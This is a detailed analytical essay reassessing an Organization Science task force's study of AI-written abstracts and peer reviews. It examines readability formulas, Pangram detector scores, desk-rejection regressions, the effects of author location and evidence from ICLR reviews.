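The style measures are fairly crude word searches. For passive voice, the software looks for a form of "be" followed by a word ending in "-ed", "-en" or "-t". Taken literally, this rule would count "is important" and "is not" as passive. For nominalizations, it looks for endings such as "-tion" and "-ment" in words of more than five letters, with 144 exceptions. The appendix names only two exceptions, "nation" and "government", so readers can't tell whether "organization" counts against an abstract, which would matter a good deal in this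 journal. AI wrote these definitions, and the code may be more precise than they are.

### How Flesch Reading Ease works

The task force bases its main result on Flesch Reading Ease:

$$\text{Score} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Most texts score between 0 and 100, but dense academic prose can score below 0. A score near 10 requires doctoral-level reading skills, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

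Suppose an abstract averages 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word. Its Flesch Reading Ease score is 206.835 − 25.375 − 160.74, or about 20.7. If the average word has 2.1 syllables instead, the score drops to about 3.8. At 1.9 syllables per word, the average sentence would have to grow from 25 words to about 42 to produce the same drop.

The formula is therefore very sensitive to word length. "We study how firms learn from failure" and "This study examines organizational learning from failure" each have seven words, and a management scholar would read either without trouble. But the first has nine syllables and scores 91, while the second has 17 and scores −6.

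The other three readability formulas add little independent evidence. The Grade Level uses the same two inputs, but its weight on sentence length, relative to word length, is nearly three times as large. The Fog and SMOG indices count long words instead of averaging syllables. If authors start using longer words, all four formulas will show worse readability.

### The decline in the journal's abstracts

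Gartenberg and colleagues calculated Flesch scores for abstracts going back to 2013, eight years before their AI scores begin. They found that the average score did not change meaningfully until November 2022, then fell steeply. By January 2026, the average was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021.

The task force doesn't report how many Flesch points make up one standard deviation, but it is probably no more than about 16, because the most and least readable abstracts are 19 standard deviations apart and the chart of the scores runs from −200 to 100. The decline would then be at most about 20 points, or one extra syllable for every four words if sentences stayed the same length.

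The task force also compared abstracts submitted in the same quarter and handled by the same editor. Those with higher AI scores did worse on all four readability formulas and contained more jargon and nominalizations. But they used less passive voice and hedging, and were more specific.

Less hedging isn't always an improvement. If a chatbot changes "our results suggest" to "our results demonstrate", the abstract gets a better hedging score even if the evidence is weak. The task force acknowledges in an endnote that less hedging and more active writing could also be read as overconfidence.

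Across abstracts, the correlation between the AI score and Flesch Reading Ease was −0.4. Differences in AI scores therefore account for about 16% of the variation in readability (the square of the correlation), but nearly all of the most readable abstracts were human-written.

AI-written abstracts may be less readable because people who write badly are more likely to use AI. The appendix tests this by comparing abstracts by the same author. Without that restriction, a fully AI-written abstract is 1.36 standard deviations less readable than a fully human one. Among abstracts by the same author, adjusted for quarter and editor, the gap is 0.95. Differences between authors and periods therefore explain at most about 30% of the gap. The rest appears within the same author's work, but it could still reflect a change of co-author, since the person who writes the abstract may differ from paper to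 paper.

### Which results depend on Pangram

Anyone with the abstracts and a syllable counter could check the decline in readability over time, but attributing it to AI requires Pangram. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram's scores rose with the share of long words. If that also holds for human-written text, some of the −0.4 correlation would appear even if AI had no effect on readability.

The task force could measure how much of the result comes from Pangram's response to long words by correlating AI scores with readability in the abstracts from before ChatGPT, since almost none of them contain AI text. The editorial and its appendix don't report this correlation.

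Other evidence suggests that the problem is limited. In tests by Shan and colleagues, a simple classifier based on style features such as the share of long words and the Gunning Fog Index scored a random AI-edited text higher than a random human one 80% of the time. The larger free version of EditLens, Pangram's underlying method, did so 97% of the time, so EditLens must pick up much more than long words.

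Researchers can also avoid relying on the detector by studying texts whose origin they know. *Not too long do read* (2025) compares very short summaries of scientific papers by people and by language models. The AI summaries scored as harder to read than both the human summaries and the original abstracts on all seven readability formulas tested, including three of the task force's four. The human summaries scored as slightly easier to read than the abstracts. Language models seem to produce prose that scores badly on these formulas even when the text is meant to make a paper easier to understand.

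### Whether the mix of AI bands explains the decline

The task force writes that "heavily AI-generated" submissions account for nearly all of the decline in readability. Its published averages allow a rough check, which is not the task force's own:

| AI band | Manuscripts after ChatGPT | Mean readability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 |
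| 70% or more | 473 | −1.27 |

The average of these means, weighted by the number of manuscripts, is −0.25. The standardised scores average about zero across all years, so abstracts from before ChatGPT must average about 0.13. Readability therefore fell by about 0.38 standard deviations between the two periods.

The fall to January 2026 should be larger because AI text was more common by then. In *Easy is Overrated*, a commentary on the study, Newport reports that the share of submissions with minimal AI had dropped to nearly 30%. The next table shows the average readability that different mixes would produce if each band kept its mean:

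| Mix of abstracts | Average readability | Fall from 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mix since ChatGPT | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| 30% in the lowest band, the rest split among the other bands as before | −0.45 | 0.58 |
| 30% in the lowest band, the rest all in the 70%+ band | −0.88 | 1.01 |
| The average that a fall of 1.28 would require | −1.15 | 1.28 |

The second row is the most realistic, and it produces a little under half of the reported decline. Even the third row, which is far more extreme than anything the task force describes, doesn't produce the full decline. The regression without author effects gives a similar result. At 1.36 standard deviations per unit of AI score, a fall of 1.28 standard deviations would require the average score to rise by 0.94, almost from fully human to fully AI.

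The fall of 1.28 is the difference between two single months, with perhaps 100 abstracts in the first and 130 in the second. Random variation could easily move this difference by 0.27 in either direction, so the true fall might be about 1.0.

Extreme values make this worse. The least readable abstract in the data is 12.9 standard deviations below average and would by itself lower the mean of a 100-abstract month by 0.13 standard deviations. Such scores probably come from formatting errors. If the software misses the full stops in a 150-word abstract, it treats the text as one sentence and lowers the score by about 127 points. Comparing whole years, or medians, would be more reliable.

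Inconsistent standardisation is another possible explanation. The task force standardised the scores over all initial submissions since 2013, but the number of abstracts varies slightly between its tables and charts, so it may not have used exactly the same scale throughout. Dividing the fall by the standard deviation of a more uniform group, such as the abstracts from 2021, would give a larger result. But to turn 0.58 into 1.28, that group's standard deviation would have to be less than half that of the full sample, which seems unlikely because about two-thirds of the full sample is from before ChatGPT.

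The remaining explanation is that readability also fell within the bands. Each band's mean covers more than three years, and abstracts from early 2026 may be less readable than those from 2023 with the same AI score. With the mix in the second row, the early 2026 abstracts would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations less readable than their bands' averages. AI could also have caused this, if newer models use longer words or if Pangram misses more of their text. Authors may also have started to write more like chatbots. The journal could test these explanations by publishing each band's average readability by month.

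AI text probably explains a large part of the decline. "Nearly all" is more than the published numbers support.

### Similar declines in other fields

A much larger study found a similar change without using a detector. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints in medicine and three arXiv collections (artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology). They tested whether the monthly trend in readability changed slope after November 2022. Readability began to worsen faster in all four fields. The Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level rose by an extra 0.36 to 0.55 grades a year in the arXiv collections and by an extra 0.17 in medicine.

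Longer words accounted for 80% to 94% of this change in the arXiv collections and 54% in medicine. Sentence length contributed little on arXiv, and in medicine it moved in the opposite direction. The researchers also measured how deeply phrases and clauses were nested within sentences. In every field, the deepest nesting began to decrease relative to the earlier trend.

In a passage that Newport quotes, the task force attributes the poor readability of AI prose partly to "more complex sentence structures". But none of its nine measures look at sentence structure beyond counting words and searching for passive verbs, and in the preprints the structure became simpler by at least one measure. There is better evidence that the words got longer.

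Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute the change to AI, since translation tools, editorial habits and fashion could all contribute. But when they checked other dates, they found that in 19 of 20 comparisons the slope changed more at November 2022 than at any of the alternatives.

In some fields the decline began earlier. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* reports that readability at machine-learning venues declined after about 2015, and faster after late 2022. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) finds that the Flesch score of papers at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, had fallen to 18.68 by 2026. It points to stacked nouns, such as "user interface adaptation" for "adaptation of the user interface". But much of the decline came after the conference removed page limits in 2021, so AI is not the only plausible cause. Organization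 Science had no such downward trend before ChatGPT, so a gradual change in academic style is a weaker explanation there.

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) finds the same association in US federal research grants. Abstracts with more estimated AI involvement had lower Flesch readability scores, in both proposals and funded projects.

### Whether the formulas measure good writing

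Nearly everyone who reviewed the editorial before publication questioned its measures of writing quality. They suggested that the formulas are poor proxies, that bad writing reflects the authors rather than AI, or that AI helps non-native speakers but not others. Gartenberg and colleagues replied in an endnote that "all traditional writing quality metrics" decline significantly with AI use. They attributed the disagreement to a strong belief in their field that AI improves writing, and left the question for future work.

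The reply doesn't answer the objection. Three of the nine measures improved, so "all" can only refer to the readability formulas and perhaps a few of the style measures. The four formulas give similar results because they measure nearly the same things, and they would do so even if word length had nothing to do with good academic writing.

The formulas also come from a very different setting. Their designers fitted them to reading-comprehension results from native English speakers, according to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025). In a 2016 article, the psychologist James Hartley called the Flesch measure outdated, unreliable and inappropriately used, according to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2016). He expected newer software to be more valid but doubted that it would capture everything that affects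 readability.

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested the formulas on 60 summaries of scientific papers that people had rated for reading ease. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the ratings:

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level | 0.16 |
| Gunning Fog Index | 0.21 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
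| Dale–Chall, which counts unfamiliar words | 0.37 |
| Best language model | 0.56 |

The formulas did badly because they rated text with long words as harder, even when the text explained those words. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this is a very serious lung disease. Readers rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most of the formulas rated it as college-level or harder.

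The formulas did better in *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), which compares them with human judgments on five datasets. The rank correlation for Flesch Reading Ease ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 in absolute value. Methods based on language models again did better than the formulas, reaching 0.73.

Flesch scores therefore give some indication of how hard a text is to read, and they are more useful for averages over thousands of abstracts than for individual ones. But neither study tested how management scholars read management abstracts. "Institutionalization" is a familiar word to a specialist, and a short word such as "field" or "logic" may have a technical meaning that the formula doesn't measure.

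Difficult prose isn't always a sign of poor work, so even a perfect measure of reading difficulty wouldn't reliably measure quality. Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch score. More complex writing was associated with better peer-review outcomes in human-written papers but worse outcomes in AI-assisted ones. They concluded that complex AI language often disguises weak research. If they are right, the problem with the journal's new abstracts is that long words are no longer even a weak sign of substance.

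In a related objection, Thiel argues that Flesch Reading Ease measures Anglo-American preferences for short sentences, common words, linear arguments and the active voice. She says a scholar trained in the German philosophical tradition could score badly and still have excellent ideas. She is right that the score doesn't measure intellectual depth, but she attributes too much to the formula, which doesn't measure the use of the active voice or the order of an argument.

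The journal's data also suggest that an author's location matters little for the readability score. Abstracts by teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries were only 0.086 standard deviations less readable than others, after adjustment for quarter, editor and the team's previous submissions. The gap between the lowest and highest AI bands was much larger, at 1.31 standard deviations.

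The best way to settle the argument would be to have editors rate a few hundred abstracts for clarity without knowing their dates or AI scores. The journal could then check how well each formula predicts the ratings. Hubarava and Ineichen call for similar studies that measure reading time and comprehension, because their data don't show whether people find the newer abstracts harder to read.

The task force doesn't believe that AI has to make writing worse, and suspects that the worst results come from authors who use it in place of their own writing and editing. The choice of model may also matter. When Shan and colleagues had three language models edit human-written texts, only GPT-OSS 120B sharply lowered the texts' reading level, as estimated by the Linsear Write formula.

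### Authors who write in a second language

Many authors outside English-speaking countries use AI editing to make their papers sound like others in their field. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, studied this in 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author based in a non-English-speaking country. They used text embeddings, as the EditLens researchers did, to compare each title and abstract with those of articles by US-based authors in the same field and year.

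After ChatGPT's release, articles with signs of AI use moved closer to American articles than other articles from the same countries did. The effect was strongest for single-country teams whose language is distant from English, and in lower-impact journals. Language had probably been the greatest obstacle for these authors.

The results call for caution, partly because the researchers identified AI use from words that had become much more common, such as "delve" and "showcase". This method will miss some AI text and flag some human text. In addition, their measure of similarity captures both topic and style. When COVID-19 research declined in 2023, for example, life-science articles became less similar to American ones, probably because their topics changed.

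These results don't contradict the journal's. Filimonovic and colleagues point out that a paper can move towards the dominant style without becoming more readable, and standard scientific English is full of long words. AI might turn a simple but slightly awkward abstract into one that sounds more like a published article and has a lower Flesch score.

But Filimonovic and colleagues also cite Prakash and colleagues (2025), who found better readability among non-native authors, especially those from countries whose languages are furthest from English. This finding conflicts more directly with the task force's results and supports the reviewers who suggested that AI helps these authors and not others. The task force could have tested this by estimating the relationship between AI scores and readability separately for teams inside and outside English-speaking countries. It had data for both groups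 but published only the average difference between them.

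## Comparing AI scores with editorial decisions

Readability formulas don't measure whether a paper has a good idea or sound data, so the task force also looked at editors' decisions. Editors desk-rejected about 70% of the submissions with the highest AI scores and 44% of those with the lowest. But most of the difference disappears in comparisons of papers by the same author, and some editors may have recognised AI prose and judged the paper more harshly for it.

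### Decisions as a measure of quality

Gartenberg and colleagues argue that it is hard to evaluate a paper's intellectual content with an algorithm, and that journals already have people who do this. Editorial decisions draw on the judgment of editors and, for papers sent out for review, several reviewers. These decisions also don't depend on Pangram or on syllable counts.

However, a decision also depends on whether a paper suits the journal and how much time the editor has. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, so they can't read each one closely. A desk rejection is best understood as an experienced editor's fairly quick judgment that a paper is unlikely to succeed at this journal.

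### Outcomes in the four bands

The table covers manuscripts submitted after ChatGPT's release. The last row is calculated from the task force's counts and is not its own:

| | 0–15% AI | 15–30% AI | 30–70% AI | 70%+ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk-rejected | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Sent to review | 56.3% | 61.1% | 43.2% | 30.4% |
| Revise and resubmit | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
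| Rejected at either stage | 84.6% | 79.4% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| Rejected, among papers with an outcome | 88% | 86% | 94% | 96% |

The task force writes that manuscripts scoring above 30% had desk rejection rates "nearly 30 percentage points higher" than those scoring below, a relative increase of 60% to 80%. These figures fit only the 70%+ band, whose rate is 26 points above the lowest band's and 31 points above the 15–30% band's. The rate for all manuscripts above 30% is 61.8% (736 of 1,190), compared with 42.7% (1,504 of 3,525) for those below, a gap of about 19 points and a relative increase of 45%.

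The task force also calls the 30% threshold a "sharp divide". The desk rejection rate rises by 18 points between the second and third bands, but it rises by another 13 points between the third and fourth. With only four averages, readers can't tell whether the rate jumps suddenly at 30% or climbs steadily. A chart of rejection rates at every score would show which it is.

The task force describes outcomes for papers scoring below 30% as "indistinguishable" from those for papers scoring near 0%. That is true of revise-and-resubmit rates, which did not differ significantly between the two lowest bands (p = 0.387). But papers in the 15–30% band were desk-rejected slightly less often than those in the lowest band (p of about 0.02 on the same simple test). Experience may be part of the reason, since the appendix by Gartenberg and colleagues shows that teams that had submitted to the journal more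 often were somewhat more likely to have an abstract in the 15–30% band.

The overall rejection rates look similar, at 84.6% in the lowest band and 87.1% in the highest, because many high-scoring papers are recent. In the highest band (70%+), 46 papers (9.7%) had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, compared with 97 (3.5%) in the lowest. Most were presumably still under review. Without these papers, the rejection rates are about 88% in the lowest band and 96% in the highest.

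Undecided papers also distort the rejection rates after review. Among reviewed papers with an outcome, 77% in the lowest band and 85% in the highest were rejected. The task force counts undecided papers too and reports 72.5% and 57.6%, which makes it look as if reviewers preferred AI-written papers. The rate for the 30–70% band is also 85%, so papers in the highest band did no worse than those in the band below once they reached reviewers. This comparison is rough because the highest band has only 98 reviewed papers with an outcome.

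Newport writes that 3.2% of high-AI papers and 12% of low-AI papers are "ultimately accepted". These are the revise-and-resubmit rates, and the journal can still reject a paper after its authors revise it.

### What else predicts a desk rejection

The task force used regressions to check whether other differences between manuscripts explain the gap. The coefficients below are in percentage points. The AI column compares a fully AI-written abstract with a fully human one, and the readability column gives the change for an abstract that is one standard deviation easier to read:

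| The regression includes | AI score, from 0 to 1 | Readability, per SD |
|---|---|---|
| AI score and readability | +29.9 | −2.7 |
| Also the quarter of submission | +26.6 | −2.8 |
| Also the authors' location | +18.7 | −2.3 |
| Also the editor | +18.8 | −2.3 |

The main text gives the first AI coefficient as 29.3 points instead of 29.9, a discrepancy too small to matter.

An increase of one standard deviation in the AI score (0.261) is associated with a rise of about 4.9 percentage points in desk rejection (0.187 × 0.261). By this measure, the AI score is about twice as strong a predictor as readability. Its coefficient is about eight times as large, but the two coefficients are in different units and can't be compared directly.

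The quarter matters because the regressions cover all submissions since January 2021, and desk rejection became more common over that period. A rough calculation (not the task force's) comparing the regression samples with the counts after ChatGPT's release suggests that editors desk-rejected about 34% of papers before the release. Afterwards, the rate was 44% even for papers whose abstracts had little or no AI text, so AI text in abstracts can't explain the whole increase. Editors may have become stricter as submissions grew, or papers may have become weaker for reasons unrelated to AI wording.

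The task force infers from these regressions that editors rejected high-scoring papers partly for "underlying quality issues" and not only for poor writing. That inference requires the regression to control for poor writing, but it controls only for the Flesch Reading Ease of the abstract. Flesch scores agree only weakly with people's judgments of how easy a text is to read. An abstract can have short words and sentences and still be vague, repetitive or empty. The AI coefficient may therefore reflect bad prose that the formula doesn't measure, as well as any weakness in the research.

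### Papers by the same author

The most important result for the question of causation is in the online appendix. The task force took 2,447 submissions by first authors who had submitted at least twice, and ran each regression with and without author fixed effects. With them, the regression compares an author's high-scoring papers with the same author's low-scoring ones. The table gives the difference in rejection between a score of 0 and a score of 1, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

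| Decision | Across authors | Same author |
|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | +25.2 (4.1) | +5.5 (5.8) |
| Any rejection | +13.9 (2.4) | +3.8 (3.2) |
| Rejection after review | +16.9 (6.5) | +10.1 (10.2) |

When papers by the same author are compared, the AI effect on desk rejection shrinks by nearly 80%, and none of the estimates is statistically significant. The high desk rejection rate for AI-written papers therefore seems to depend more on which authors use AI than on what AI does to a given author's work.

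Thiel argues that this finding could have been the headline. She is right that it deserved more attention, since the task force gave it only one sentence in the main text, an endnote and an appendix table. But she also writes that the effect "disappears entirely", and concludes that it is all about who uses AI heavily. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for desk rejection runs from about −6 to +17 percentage points, which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

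The same-author estimate could be too low for two reasons. Errors in Pangram's scores tend to pull it towards zero, because they make up a larger part of the differences between one author's papers than of the differences between all papers. The sample also leaves out first authors with a single submission, who might include many of the people sending in hastily generated papers. But the estimate could be too high if authors write their best papers themselves and use AI for the rest.

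Even among abstracts by the same author, those written by AI are about 0.95 standard deviations harder to read. But in the task force's regression, a drop in readability of that size raises the chance of desk rejection by only about two percentage points.

Gartenberg and colleagues concede in an endnote that they can't separate the effect of AI from the quality of an author's manuscripts, or from possible bias based on who the author is. They add that the distinction makes little difference to the journal, which receives too many AI submissions either way. That is reasonable about workload, since editors have to process a weak paper whatever made it weak. But the distinction matters a lot in choosing a remedy. If the same authors would write equally weak papers by hand, a rule against AI prose would change the wording of those papers and might reduce their number, but it wouldn't make them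 better.

The task force suggests two explanations for the poor outcomes of papers with AI scores above 30%. Authors with weak manuscripts may use AI as a last resort, or they may accept its output with too little scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Both are plausible, but if they were the main explanations, an author's AI-heavy papers should do clearly worse than the same author's other papers. There is only weak evidence of that. Lasting differences between authors, such as their training or how well they know the journal, could explain the results at least as well.

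### Whether editors recognised AI writing

The task force's interpretation assumes that editors judged these papers without knowing that AI had written them. The task force describes editors as "likely" unaware and argues that they were unlikely to flag manuscripts as AI during the period it studied. Newport goes further and says the editors did not know. They didn't have the Pangram scores, which the task force calculated afterwards, but they may have recognised the style of AI writing.

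The task force's own statements suggest that some editors noticed AI writing. In the newsletter for the March–April 2026 issue of Organization Science, Pierce joked that the journal had received the three papers a reader sent in the previous month, "shortly followed by a senior editors email asking about the peculiar writing". He gives no date for the email, but the joke depends on editors noticing such prose. The study grew out of editors' impressions of such papers. In an essay that Newport quotes, the task force tells editors and reviewers that they "probably already know this" from the feel of the manuscripts.

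None of this shows how often editors recognised AI writing or when they started to. Editors had read much less chatbot prose by early 2023 than by late 2025. They can also find a paper odd without suspecting AI.

A study of university admissions provides better evidence that experienced readers can spot AI text without a detector. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers at a US master's program to rate essays on quality and on how likely AI was to have written them. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI essay as the likelier of the two about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the applicant's background, an automated measure of the essay's quality and whether AI had actually written it.

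Among real applicants, each AI-written essay was also associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for many other differences between applicants. The gap grew to 2.6 points when the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, because the AI-written essays were better on average. Unlike Organization Science, the program prohibited AI, so its staff had more reason to penalise it. Still, the study shows that AI writing can be associated with worse decisions even when the writing is good.

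If the journal's editors reacted in a similar way, their decisions would not be an independent check on the AI score. Both would depend on the same prose, and editors would reject high-scoring papers more often even if the research were just as good. The claim that rejection reveals hidden weakness would then be partly circular. It wouldn't be entirely wrong, because editors may have learned from experience that papers in this style tend to lack substance.

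The task force could look into this with data it already has. If editors became better at recognising AI text and rejected papers because of it, the gap in desk rejection should have grown between 2023 and 2025. Changes in the authors and in the language models could also affect that trend, so an experiment would be more convincing. Volunteer editors could screen old submissions with either the original abstract or an AI-reworded version, assigned at random. The research would be identical, so any difference in their decisions would come from the prose.

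### Authors outside English-speaking countries

Author location has the largest coefficient in the desk rejection regressions. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries were 32 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than other teams with the same AI score and readability. That is more than the estimated difference between a fully human abstract and a fully AI-written one. Adding location to the regression cuts the AI coefficient by 30%, from 26.6 to 18.7 points, because these teams use more AI and face more rejections whether they use it or not.

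The task force acknowledges that location is a noisy measure of language. A native English speaker in Paris counts as non-native, while a team with only one co-author in the United States does not. Location may also reflect topic, methods, contacts or familiarity with the journal as much as language.

Many authors use AI in the hope that better English will help them get published. To see whether it does, the task force tested whether the link between AI scores and rejection differed for teams outside English-speaking countries. For desk rejections, the link was practically the same, with a difference of −0.6 percentage points (standard error 4.4). The task force concludes that AI "is not leveling the playing field".

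This result doesn't show that AI fails to help these authors. The teams in the group that use AI most may have the weakest English or the least experience, and they might have done even worse without it. Comparing papers by the same authors within each group of countries would be a better test, but the task force published same-author results only for all authors combined. The task force also says that AI doesn't help newcomers to the field, but none of its published regressions of editorial decisions includes authors' experience.

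After review, the pattern changes. The table gives the estimated difference in rejection from a team in the English-speaking group with a fully human abstract, in percentage points. The combined figures are calculated from the task force's coefficients:

| | Fully human abstract | Fully AI-written abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Other teams | 0 | +10.8 |
| Teams outside English-speaking countries | +9.9 | +6.4 |

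For teams in the English-speaking group, a fully AI-written abstract is associated with a 10.8-point higher chance of rejection after review. For other teams, the interaction term is −14.3 points, so a fully AI-written abstract is associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of rejection. The task force concludes only that these teams are "not doubly hurt", and does not take the result as evidence that AI helps them. This caution seems right because the interaction, though significant at the 5% level, is one of several tests and covers only papers that editors had already sent out for review.

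Both penalties are also much smaller at this stage. In the task force's tables, the AI penalty falls from 18.8 to 7.2 points and the location penalty from 32.1 to 8.1, which are larger drops than the "nearly half" reported in its text. The regression probably counts undecided papers as not rejected, which would make both estimates somewhat too small, although comparing papers from the same quarter removes much of that problem.

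Thiel thinks the location result is a key finding that the task force should have explored further. In her view, many non-native authors can write proper English but organise their arguments in ways that Anglo-American readers find unfamiliar. Reviewers who complain about the "writing" may be reacting to that organisation. AI can translate such an argument into English without giving it the structure that the journal's readers expect, so it doesn't remove the disadvantage.

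The data are compatible with her account. The location gap remains after adjustment for readability, so long words and sentences don't explain it. It also shrinks once reviewers who know the topic have read the paper, as one might expect if a quick first screening penalises an unfamiliar style. But the gap would also shrink if desk editors rejected the weakest papers from these teams, and nobody has measured how the manuscripts organise their arguments. Differences in topic and methods are at least as plausible an explanation.

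### Published and rejected papers

The task force also scored the abstracts of articles that Organization Science published between 2021 and early 2026. The vast majority scored below 15%, and a few fell between 15% and 30%. Gartenberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but admit that it is too early to know how recent submissions will fare. A paper can spend years in revision, so many of these articles were probably first submitted before AI writing was common.

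The researchers then looked for rejected papers elsewhere and couldn't find most of them. They first say that papers with scores below 15% were the most likely to be published in any journal, a claim WashU repeats. Two sentences later, they say that papers with scores of 70% or more were the most likely, at 1.9% compared with 0.8% for papers below 15%. The first claim is true only of the number of papers published. The rates correspond to about 8 of 412 papers in the highest band and 33 of 4,180 in the lowest.

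With only eight papers, the difference could easily shrink or vanish as more rejected manuscripts are published. The low-scoring group had more time to be published, since at least a third of it dates from before ChatGPT. None of the eight appeared in a top or otherwise selective journal. The data show that some peer-reviewed journals publish heavily AI-written papers, but there are too few papers to compare the bands.

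### How editors should use the scores

The task force thinks editors could use AI scores as an extra flag when deciding which submissions need a closer look before going to reviewers. It opposes automatic rejection because it thinks this would be premature and would encourage people to game the system. *More Versus Better, Part III* again suggests that detectors may be useful for initial screening but "not as automated gatekeepers", and offers this as a possibility for discussion, not a recommendation.

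The task force's own results support this caution. The next table shows what would have happened if the journal had automatically rejected every paper above a given score since ChatGPT's release. The calculation is not the task force's:

| Automatic rejection at | Papers that reviewers would have been spared | Revise-and-resubmit invitations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 144 of 2,475 (6%) | 15 of 485 (3%) |
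| 30% or more | 454 of 2,475 (18%) | 55 of 485 (11%) |

Under the stricter rule, the journal would have lost about one in nine of the papers that editors considered promising. The milder rule would have saved reviewers little work, because editors already desk-reject most of the papers it would catch. It would have saved editors more work, since one submission in ten falls in the 70%+ band. But authors would soon learn to rewrite their abstracts until the abstracts passed.

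Some organisers have chosen automatic thresholds anyway. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its 2026 position paper track (18.4%) without review, using Pangram scores and, for some papers, the authors' other submissions or their statements about AI use. For another 123, authors could appeal by providing a version history showing that the ideas predated the AI edits. The track had told authors that people must write the papers and could use AI only for copyediting, so a high score was evidence that someone had broken a rule. At Organization Science, a high score only predicts that editors will probably dislike the paper, which is a much weaker reason to reject it unread.

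Even a flag would affect later research. The task force wants journals to repeat studies like this one often, because the technology and authors' habits are changing. But once editors can see the scores, their decisions will partly reflect them, and a correlation between scores and decisions will be weaker evidence about quality. Isley and colleagues faced a similar problem. The master's program overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results, so they left the most recent year's decisions out of their analysis.

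## Measuring AI text in peer reviews

More than 30% of recent reviews at Organization Science contain some AI text, by Pangram's scores. AI-written reviews are much harder to read and use more words about theory and fewer about data. Gartenberg and colleagues also conclude that these reviews cover a narrower range of topics and that editors probably ignore them, but the evidence for both claims is thin.

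### Scoring whole reviews

The task force scored the full text of each review, so it didn't need a stand-in like the abstract. Reviews average about 1,120 words, which gives Pangram several times as much text to analyze as an abstract would. Pangram has to split most reviews this long into windows, and it averages the window scores, weighted by length, to get the review's score. Suppose a reviewer has a chatbot write a 400-word summary of the paper, then adds 720 words of criticism by hand. If the summary scores 0.95 and the criticism 0.02, the review scores 0.35, which puts it in the 30–70% band even though the reviewer wrote all of the criticism.

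The scores leave out the 21% of reviews that arrived as PDFs. If reviewers tend to paste in what a chatbot writes, the typed reviews overstate AI use. But chatbots also produce formatted documents with headings and lists, and a reviewer might upload one to keep the formatting. If 30% of the typed reviews contain AI text, the share for all reviews is

$$0.79 \times 30\% + 0.21 \times x$$

where $x$ is the share among the uploads. The total is 24% if none of the uploads contain AI text, 36% if 60% of them do, and 45% if they all do.

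Scoring a random sample of 200 uploaded reviews would narrow this range. The estimate for uploads would have a margin of error of at most seven percentage points, which would add only about 1.5 points of uncertainty to the share for all reviews. This seems feasible, since the task force scored 230 full manuscripts.

### How much AI text the reviews contain

The 30–70% band has grown fastest. The task force writes that its "experiments suggest" substantial AI use in this band, but it doesn't describe the experiments. Reviews scoring 70% or more are still rare. The main text mentions a comparison with 118 of them, but the appendix chart of the same comparison has 188, so one number is probably a typo. Either way, these reviews make up about 1% to 2% of those scored since 2021.

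The task force gives no false positive rate for reviews. If 5.3% of human-written reviews score 15% or more, as abstracts did in the placebo period, and Pangram misses no AI-written reviews, an observed share of 30% corresponds to a true share of about 26%. The real error rate may be lower because reviews are longer than abstracts. When Emi ran Pangram's EditLens model on 2022 reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited and none as fully AI-generated.

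Papers with AI-written abstracts also got reviews with higher AI scores, but mostly because both kinds of AI text became more common over time. In the appendix, the average score of a paper's reviews is 0.176 higher for a fully AI-written abstract than for a fully human one. Adjusting for the quarter and the editors reduces the difference to 0.032. Some of the remaining difference could come from reviewers quoting the manuscript.

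### Reviews at a machine-learning conference

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can check them for AI text. Emi analysed the 2026 conference's reviews, labelled 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Nature reported the 21% figure in late 2025. Reviewers could use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review potentially violated the conference's code of ethics.

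Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, dispute that figure. They took 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce new versions with different amounts of human input. For the versions by newer models, Pangram 3.0 gave these results:

| How the review came about | Labelled "AI" |
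|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% |
| A person wrote it and AI polished it | 3.1% |
| AI expanded a person's key points | 92.6% |
| AI wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% |
| AI wrote it with extra advice on reviewing | 99.3% |

Pangram separated the first row from the last two almost perfectly. But it labelled nearly all the reviews in the third row "AI", although a person had supplied the judgments. Saha and colleagues therefore argue that the 21% probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship. They are right that the label doesn't show whether a reviewer read the paper and dictated five objections or uploaded the paper without reading it. Nobody knows how many ICLR reviewers worked in each way, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

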